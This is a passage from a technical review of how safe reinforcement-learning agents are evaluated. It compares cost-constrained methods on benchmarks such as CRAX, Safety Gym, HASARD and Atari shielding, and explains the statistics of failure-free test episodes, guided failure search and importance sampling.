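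The speed limits differ as well, because each depends on how fast that robot runs without the constraint. On Level 1, the limit is 0.74 metres per second for the Hopper and 2.62 for the Ant, so a speed of 1 metre per second violates the Hopper's limit but not the Ant's.

Tomilin and colleagues tested PPO and seven safety methods on eight tasks with three difficulty levels each. A method won a task if it earned the most reward among the methods that counted as safe.

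| Method | How it handles cost | Wins out of 24 | Share of tasks in which it was safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Raises a penalty when cost exceeds the limit | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each change to the policy | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 3 | 58% |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a penalty during training | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 2 | 12% |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the penalty with an engineering controller | 1 | 79% |
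| PPOCost | Subtracts cost from reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPOSauté | Tells the agent how much of its budget is left | 1 | 25% |

No method dominates. P3O wins the most tasks, while PPOLag is safe most often but earns little reward. PPO wins two tasks even though it ignores cost. On Level 1 of Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, even PPO stays within the limit, so a "safe" result there doesn't show whether a method can control cost.

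Ranking the methods by cost during training gives a third order. For four of the methods on Level 1, Tomilin and colleagues measured how far the cost exceeded the limit of 25, averaged over the whole run. P3O, which had the most wins overall, had the largest excess on all but one of the tasks where any method exceeded the limit. On Humanoid Velocity, its average excess was larger than the limit itself, although its final policy was safe.

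Tuning can also change the rankings. On one task, lowering a single learning-algorithm setting unrelated to safety raised the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. So when two papers rank algorithms differently, the cause may be tuning rather than how they count failures.

### Why a budget cannot mean "never"

Any positive limit on expected cost permits some unsafe steps. Wagner and colleagues accept this for gradual costs such as battery use or wear, but set the limit to 0 for catastrophes. Because costs cannot be negative, a policy meets this limit only if its probability of an unsafe step is 0.

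Existing algorithms often handle this limit badly. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), for example, ignores reward whenever its policy exceeds the limit and makes the change that cuts cost the most. With a limit of 0, it can spend most of its training this way. In a task that rewarded a simulated car for driving in a circle, CPO's car mostly moved back and forth near the centre, which was safe but earned little reward.

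*SB-TRPO* calculates the largest cost reduction that a small change to the policy could achieve. It then requires only part of that reduction, 75% in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, an idealized version reaches the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost. The practical version relies on approximations and did not reach zero cost on the harder tasks.

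They also report two measures designed for a limit of 0. If $R_i$ and $C_i$ are the total reward and cost of episode *i*, then over *N* episodes

$$\text{safety probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[C_i = 0], \qquad \text{safe reward} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\mathbf{1}[C_i = 0].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[C_i=0]$ is 1 if an episode has no cost and 0 otherwise. Safety probability is therefore the share of episodes with no cost, and safe reward counts the reward from all other episodes as zero.

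On the Point Goal task of Safety-Gymnasium, agents trained with the new method had an average cost of 18 per episode. They would count as safe under a limit of 25, yet about a third of their episodes contained a violation.

Average cost and safety probability can also rank agents differently. Wagner and colleagues compared 11 methods on seven tasks, with five runs each. In Car Push, where a car pushes a box past hazards, the new method had the fourth-lowest average cost but only the ninth-highest safety probability. The last column of the table divides average cost by the share of unsafe episodes.

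| Method | Average cost per episode | Safety probability | Average cost of an unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 14 | 0.71 | 48 |
| PCPO | 17 | 0.82 | 94 |
| RCPO | 19 | 0.81 | 100 |
| P3O | 28 | 0.76 | 117 |

The new method's agents had violations more often than those of the other three methods, but their violations were shorter. The other three methods are therefore better in this task if one touch is a catastrophe, while the new method is better if harm builds up with time spent in the hazard. The order of the other ten methods hardly changed. Only six of the 55 pairs among all 11 methods switched order, and five of those involved the new method. The results varied widely between runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

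The reverse happened in a task where a swimming robot had to obey a speed limit. P3O had a lower average cost than SB-TRPO, 0.22 against 0.87, but fewer clean episodes, 88% against 98%.

Wagner and colleagues also retrained four existing methods with a limit of 15 instead of 0. In the swimming task, CPO's share of clean episodes fell from 99% to 0.1%. The researchers say the higher limit did not substantially raise reward on the easier tasks, but their table contains exceptions. In the circle task, for example, CPO's safe reward rose from about 1 to 8.3, while its share of clean episodes fell from 99% to 54%.

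When rewards are negative, safe reward can improve as an agent becomes less safe. An agent that completes every episode safely and earns −1 in each has a safe reward of −1. If half of its episodes became unsafe, those would count as 0 and its safe reward would rise to −0.5. Several methods in the comparison had negative rewards, so readers also need to look at safety probability.

### The longest run of unsafe steps

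Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that equal total costs do not mean equal risk, because a total treats rare but severe events the same as frequent mild ones. In their view, a long stay in an unsafe area is worse than several brief visits, which can also help an agent learn where the boundary is.

They propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). Training proceeds in batches of one or more episodes, and each batch receives the score

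$$\max_{\text{episodes in the batch}} \frac{\text{longest run of unsafe steps}}{\text{length of the episode}}.$$

The researchers average these scores separately for the first, middle and last third of training. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, they keep only the worst 10% of batches. Dividing by the episode's length prevents an agent from looking safe just because it falls early. A robot that speeds for 90 steps in a row scores 0.9 if it falls at step 100, but 0.09 if it lasts for 1,000 steps.

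In one custom test task, an agent tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden circle without entering it. WCSAC is a method that gives extra weight to the episodes with the highest cost. On the task's hardest level, the comparison between CPO and WCSAC gave a different result on each of three measures.

| Measure | CPO | WCSAC | Safer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rate over training | 0.11 | 0.11 | Tie |
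| EMCC, last third of training | 0.20 | 0.50 | CPO |
| Cost per episode after training, with a limit of 5 | 8.28 | 0.01 | WCSAC |

Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely, although its final policy broke the limit and WCSAC's did not.

Another of their comparisons is less convincing because the two algorithms used different batch sizes. In a Safety-Gymnasium task, SAC-Lag had a higher cost rate than TRPO-Lagrangian, 0.33 against 0.17, but a lower EMCC in every third of training. A SAC-Lag batch contained one episode, while a TRPO-Lagrangian batch contained 20 and received the score of its worst episode. If episodes were independent, keeping the worst 10% of batches would select SAC-Lag's worst 10% of episodes but only about the worst 0.5% of TRPO-Lagrangian's, which alone could produce a large gap in EMCC. The comparison of CPO with WCSAC is stronger evidence, because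 CPO had the lower score despite its larger batches.

A bad policy can also have a low EMCC. On three levels of the circle task, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC late in training because it took the shortest path through the forbidden area. For this reason, Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the total cost.

EMCC equates severity with duration, which suits some dangers better than others. Suppose one robot spends 20 consecutive steps in a hazard, while another touches 20 separate objects for one step each. Both have a total cost of 20, but the first has the worse EMCC. This ranking is right if the hazard is a hot surface. But if each contact is a collision with a person, the second robot has injured 20 people and the first only one.

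### Poison, lava and bystanders

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) applies per-step costs to six tasks built on the video game Doom. The agent sees only what a player would see, and an episode lasts up to a minute of game time.

| Task | Goal | What costs | Default budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | Deliver weapons | Carrying too much | 50 |
| Volcanic Venture | Gather items on platforms | Standing on lava | 50 |
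| Precipice Plunge | Descend into a cave | Damage from falls | 50 |
| Remedy Rush | Collect health items | Picking up poison | 5 |
| Collateral Damage | Shoot moving targets | Harming neutral characters | 5 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | Blow up barrels | Harming neutral characters or oneself | 5 |

The costs grow with severity, so a fall from a greater height has a higher cost. But these costs cover very different events. Carrying too many weapons slows the agent down, which is closer to poor performance than to catastrophe, whereas the two shooting tasks involve injuries to bystanders. Even in those tasks, the default budget permits some harm. The benchmark also offers versions in which any violation has an immediate consequence.

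In *HASARD*, Tomilin and colleagues tested PPO and five safety methods, with five runs each. They judge PPOPID the most effective and say it consistently meets the constraints. However, its average cost exceeded the default budget by at most 5% in nine of the 18 combinations of task and level. These overruns are harmless if the budget is approximate, but the Safety Gym rule would rank each of these results below every policy within the limit. In the easiest version of Volcanic Venture, PPOPID earned 45.2 points at a cost of 50.5, and P3O earned 43.6 at a cost of 46.1. P3O ranks first under a strict limit of 50, but allowing a 2% tolerance would put PPOPID first.

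A method trained to stay within a cost budget is also not rewarded for going far below it. In the easiest version of Precipice Plunge, PPOPID scored 232 with a cost of 44, while PPOCost, which subtracts cost from reward, scored 238 with a cost of 0.7. Reporting only whether each method stayed within the budget would show no difference in safety between them. PPOCost does not always work well, however. In the easiest version of Collateral Damage, its cost was almost five times the budget, and in the hardest version of Remedy Rush, it had almost no cost because it collected almost nothing.

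### Combined rules in five Atari games

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses one combined rule for each of five Atari games and counts a step as a violation if it breaks any part of that rule. Each agent took 10 million steps, so the comparison avoids the problem of counting per game.

The underlying agent, DreamerV3, learns a model of the game and practises inside it. The researchers compared plain DreamerV3 with a version that adds an adjustable penalty for violations and another that uses their shield.

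| Game | Events that break the rule | Violations: plain agent | Violations: with penalty | Violations: with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | Hit by an enemy, overheated gun | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| Double Dunk | Stepping off the court, shooting before clearing the ball | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | Crashing the car | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| Kung-Fu Master | Losing a life or energy | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
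| Seaquest | Hit by an enemy, out of oxygen, surfacing without a diver | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The shielded agent had the fewest violations of the three in every game, so it ranks first however the games are combined, but the order of the other two can change. The penalty reduced total violations across all five games by 24%, but increased them by 20% when Double Dunk is excluded. A sum gives the most weight to games with frequent violations, which may not be the games where violations matter most.

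Combining the rules within each game involves a similar choice. The shield cut violations in Kung-Fu Master by 97%, but the total does not separate lost lives from lost energy. If most violations were losses of energy, the total could have fallen sharply while the agent died as often as before.

The shield's advantage also depends on which algorithm it is compared with. In Enduro, two older algorithms that use no model of the game, IQN and Rainbow, had fewer violations (129,012 and 108,000) than the shielded agent. The researchers could not explain this result.

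Each figure comes from a single training run. In *CRAX*, Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval was about ±40% of the mean even with three runs per method. Their tasks and algorithms were different, but this suggests that the penalty's reductions of 10% in Assault and 12% in Seaquest could easily be due to chance. The shield's reductions of 92% in Double Dunk and 97% in Kung-Fu Master are much harder to attribute to chance.

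| Game | Best score: plain agent | Best score: with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shielded agent also matched or beat the plain agent's best score in every game except Enduro, where the difference was negligible. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests that reward and safety were probably aligned in these games but warns that they might not always be. Higher-scoring agents also tended to be safer in the tests with 43 Atari safety rules, but intrinsic fear raised scores in Seaquest without reducing the rate of lost lives.

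### Changing the label as well as the count

Most of these reversals come from counting the same cost signal in different ways. They are individual cases from large tables of results, so they show that a ranking can change but not how often it does. To measure the effect of the label itself, researchers would need to score the same trained agents under two or more definitions of failure. They could do this with the results from the 43 Atari rules, which cover the same seven agents under every rule, by comparing the agents' rankings across rules.

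Safety Gym makes this kind of test easy to run because, at every step, it reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe object with an active constraint, as well as the combined cost. In an arena that contained all five kinds, researchers could record each agent's episodes once and then rank the agents under each of the 31 possible combinations of costs. They would also need to state which costs each agent had trained on, because an agent that learned to avoid only hazards has an advantage when only hazards count.

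## How many failure-free episodes support a claim of safety?

If an agent completes 128 test episodes without a failure, its measured failure rate is zero, but an agent that fails once in a thousand episodes would usually produce the same record. A clean record can therefore support only an upper limit on the failure rate, which depends on the number of episodes and on how many failures the label would have missed.

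### The limit after zero failures

If an agent fails in any episode with probability *p*, the chance of *n* episodes in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit $p_u$ is the failure rate at which a clean record would have a chance of only 5%:

$$(1-p_u)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect.

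| Failure-free episodes | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Each of the 43 Atari safety rules was checked with 30 starts, and Tomilin and colleagues used 128 evaluation episodes in *CRAX*.

The limit means that if the true rate were higher, a failure-free record of this length would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower. A single failure in 128 episodes would raise the limit from 2.3% to about 3.7%, so a test of this size can barely distinguish an agent with no failures from an agent with one.

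The limit also applies per episode, and episodes can be short. The simulated walker's episodes last at most eight seconds, so 10,000 of them amount to at most about 22 hours of walking. Observing no falls in that time is still compatible with an average of one fall every seven and a half hours.

### What the limit assumes

The formula requires independent episodes. If both the agent and the simulator are deterministic, repeating a start repeats the whole episode. A test with 128 episodes from 16 different starts would therefore count as 16 episodes, and the limit would be 17% instead of 2.3%.

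The formula is also valid only if the agent stays the same and was not chosen for its clean record. Suppose a laboratory tests 50 agents for 128 episodes each, and each agent has a true failure rate of 3%. On average, one of them will complete all its episodes without a failure by luck. The formula would then give that agent an upper limit of 2.3%, below its true rate. The laboratory can avoid this error by testing the chosen agent again on new episodes.

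Finally, conditions in use must match those in the test. For example, ten thousand failure-free episodes on a flat floor give no upper bound on how often a robot will fall on stairs.

### When the label misses failures

Suppose the label catches each real failure with probability *s*, independently of the others. If the real failure rate is *p*, the label marks at least a share *sp* of all episodes. A clean record limits that share to $p_u$, so the limit on the real rate is roughly

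$$p \le \frac{p_u}{s}.$$

False alarms do not weaken this limit, because they can only increase the number of episodes labelled as failures. If the label detects half of all failures, *s* is 0.5 and the limits double to 19% for 30 episodes, 4.6% for 128 and 0.06% for 10,000.

The value of *s* is usually unknown. When researchers report no side effects in a medical trial, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly they looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

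Estimating *s* requires examples of real failures. If the label marked all 20 failures in a sample, the same reasoning would give a 95% lower limit on *s* of $0.05^{1/20}$, or about 86%. But a safe agent supplies few examples, and failures from other agents may be easier or harder to detect, especially if those agents were not trained to avoid the label. If the label cannot mark any of an agent's failures, *s* is 0 and no number of clean episodes puts an upper limit on the real failure rate.

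### Searching for rare failures

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million failure-free episodes. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) searched for failures directly instead of waiting for them to occur.

The experiments used two simulated tasks. In the first, a car drives around a randomly generated track, and any collision with a wall counts as a failure. In the second, a humanoid robot starts in a randomly chosen standing pose and must stay standing. It fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. Either failure ends the episode.

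The finished agents failed too rarely to show which starts were dangerous. A typical humanoid agent failed once in 110,000 episodes, after training for fewer than 300,000. Earlier in training, however, the agents had failed much more often. The search uses those failures as follows:

1. During training, the software records the start of each episode, whether the agent failed, how far training had progressed and, for the humanoid, how much random noise affected its actions.
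2. A neural network learns to predict the chance of failure from these records. It leaves out the beginning of training, when the agent fails very often.
3. To test the finished agent, the search draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk.
4. It repeats the third step with new random starts until the agent fails.

The predictions do not need to be accurate probabilities, because estimates that are all ten times too high still put the starts in the right order.

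The table shows the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure. Each entry is the median across five agents, with the range in brackets.

| Task | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |

For the humanoid, random testing would take about 77 hours to find a failure. The guided search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, which is more than the agent's entire training used. A laboratory that ran a shorter test could easily conclude that the robot never falls.

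Uesato and colleagues also tested agents from the starting poses that had caused failures during training. This usually found humanoid failures faster than random testing, taking a median of 10,000 episodes. But one of the five agents no longer failed from any of the old poses and still failed from others, because it had learned to handle those particular poses without losing the underlying weakness.

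The guided search relies on weaker agents failing in ways similar to the finished agent. If a new kind of failure appeared only at the end of training, the network would have few or no examples of it. A guided search that finds no failures therefore does not prove that the agent is safe. The 3/*n* rule does not apply to such a search either, because its starts are not a random sample of those in ordinary use.

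The search also finds only what the label recognises, so it shares the label's missed failures and false alarms.

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) contains a real example of such a false alarm. It describes a search for speed commands that a four-legged robot could not follow. Some of the failures found occurred when a fast command sent the robot towards boxes at the edge of its area and its obstacle avoidance stopped it. The robot had failed to match the commanded speed, but stopping was the safe thing to do.

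### From failures found to a failure rate

A guided search picks dangerous starts on purpose, so the share of its runs that fail is much higher than the agent's ordinary failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving less weight to starts that the search picks too often. If *P(x)* is the probability of start *x* in ordinary use and *Q(x)* its probability in the search, the estimated failure rate is

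$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\, C_i,$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 otherwise. A failure from a start that the search picks ten times too often counts as a tenth of a failure.

Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes this method needed to estimate the true failure rate within a factor of three 95% of the time. It needed 750 episodes for driving and 15,000 for the humanoid, while random testing needed 11,000 and 510,000, respectively. If the network wrongly rates a dangerous starting condition as safe, the method will rarely test it, and the estimate will often be too low.

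They also used the method to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. Random testing could not distinguish between 36 of them, because none had failed by the end of the evaluation. The version chosen with the guided method was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with random testing.

Importance sampling does not by itself strengthen the evidence from a failure-free record. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski et al., 2026) derives an upper limit on the failure rate for weighted tests. If half of the *n* tests come from a region suspected of causing failures and none of them fails, the formula gives a 95% limit of about 17/*n*, nearly six times the 3/*n* from ordinary testing. The method helps when the tests do contain failures. In a simulated braking task,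 where a collision within ten seconds counted as a failure, the importance-sampling limit approached the true failure rate faster than the standard limit.

### Newer search methods

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, replaced random sampling of starting conditions with a step-by-step search. Their tool changes the conditions that most affect the predicted risk of failure, such as the position of a parked car. It found 50% more failures than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues on a parking task, a humanoid and a self-driving car.

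On the same three tasks, *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict a whole episode from a given start. The table shows the average number of new failures found in 50 simulator runs.

| Task | What counts as a failure | DreamTest | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | The car collides or does not park | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Humanoid | The robot falls within 300 steps | 21.5 | 17.6 |
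| DonkeyCar | The car leaves the road | 12.2 | 6.8 |

Random testing found fewer than one failure in the parking and DonkeyCar tasks and at most four in the humanoid task. In the humanoid task, the difference between DreamTest and its best competitor could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues counted only new failures because a search can keep finding the same failure. In one DonkeyCar experiment, the search produced about 37 failures in 50 runs, but 33 of them were exact repeats of failures in the training records.

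The DonkeyCar results also show how much a failure rate depends on the test conditions. The finished agent left the road on 12.8% of the roads from its training records, a rate that would produce about six failures in 50 runs. Random testing found fewer than one, so the two sets of roads probably differed in difficulty.

All of these methods choose only how an episode starts. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, also choose disturbances during the episode. To test a controller that balances a pendulum, their method learns to push the pendulum further in the direction it already leans. It found failures in both directions, while 200 ordinary runs contained none. They note that ordinary sampling may need billions of runs when the failure rate is around one in a billion.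 Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate rates this low for events caused by an agent's own random choices.

Researchers can also use the search to improve an agent. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that training robots on situations with high predicted risk reduced failure rates by 59–67% in walking and object-handling tasks. The improved robot is a new agent, so failure-free episodes recorded before the change no longer count towards its limit.

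### Failures in training and failures of the finished agent

Failures during training measure how much harm an agent would cause while it learns (safe exploration), while failures in tests after training measure how safe the final policy is.

An agent can exceed the cost limit during training and still be within it at the end. This happened with three of the four safety methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked in the Humanoid Velocity task of *CRAX*. The fourth did not exceed the limit.

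A count of training failures also depends on when counting starts. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, define a mistake as reaching a state that ends the episode. They first train a safety policy in simulation. In the second phase, another policy learns the task, and the safety policy takes over whenever that policy gets too close to a mistake. Only mistakes in the second phase count against safe exploration. That is reasonable if the first phase always takes place in a simulator, but a robot that had to learn both policies in the real world would make mistakes in both phases.

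Xu and colleagues measured the gap between the two kinds of failure by rerunning starts from the training records with the finished agent.

| Task | Starts rerun | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures | Failure rate in training records | Failure rate of finished agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.0% | 6.6% |
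| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 11.5% | 12.8% |

The failure rate in the training records was higher than the finished agent's failure rate in parking and lower in DonkeyCar. For the humanoid, the two rates were similar, but more than half of the starts that had caused a failure in training no longer did. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because each start was rerun only once.

More training does not guarantee a safer agent. Uesato and colleagues found that the reliability of their humanoid agents rose and fell during training. An agent's failure rate also depends on how it chooses its actions. Their driving agent picked actions partly at random while learning, and always taking the most likely action in tests roughly halved its failure rate.

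An agent's training record can also be free of failures because of outside protection. Without the Blocker, the Pong agent that still attempted a catastrophe in about 1.2% of episodes would have had a 79% chance of causing at least one in 128 episodes.
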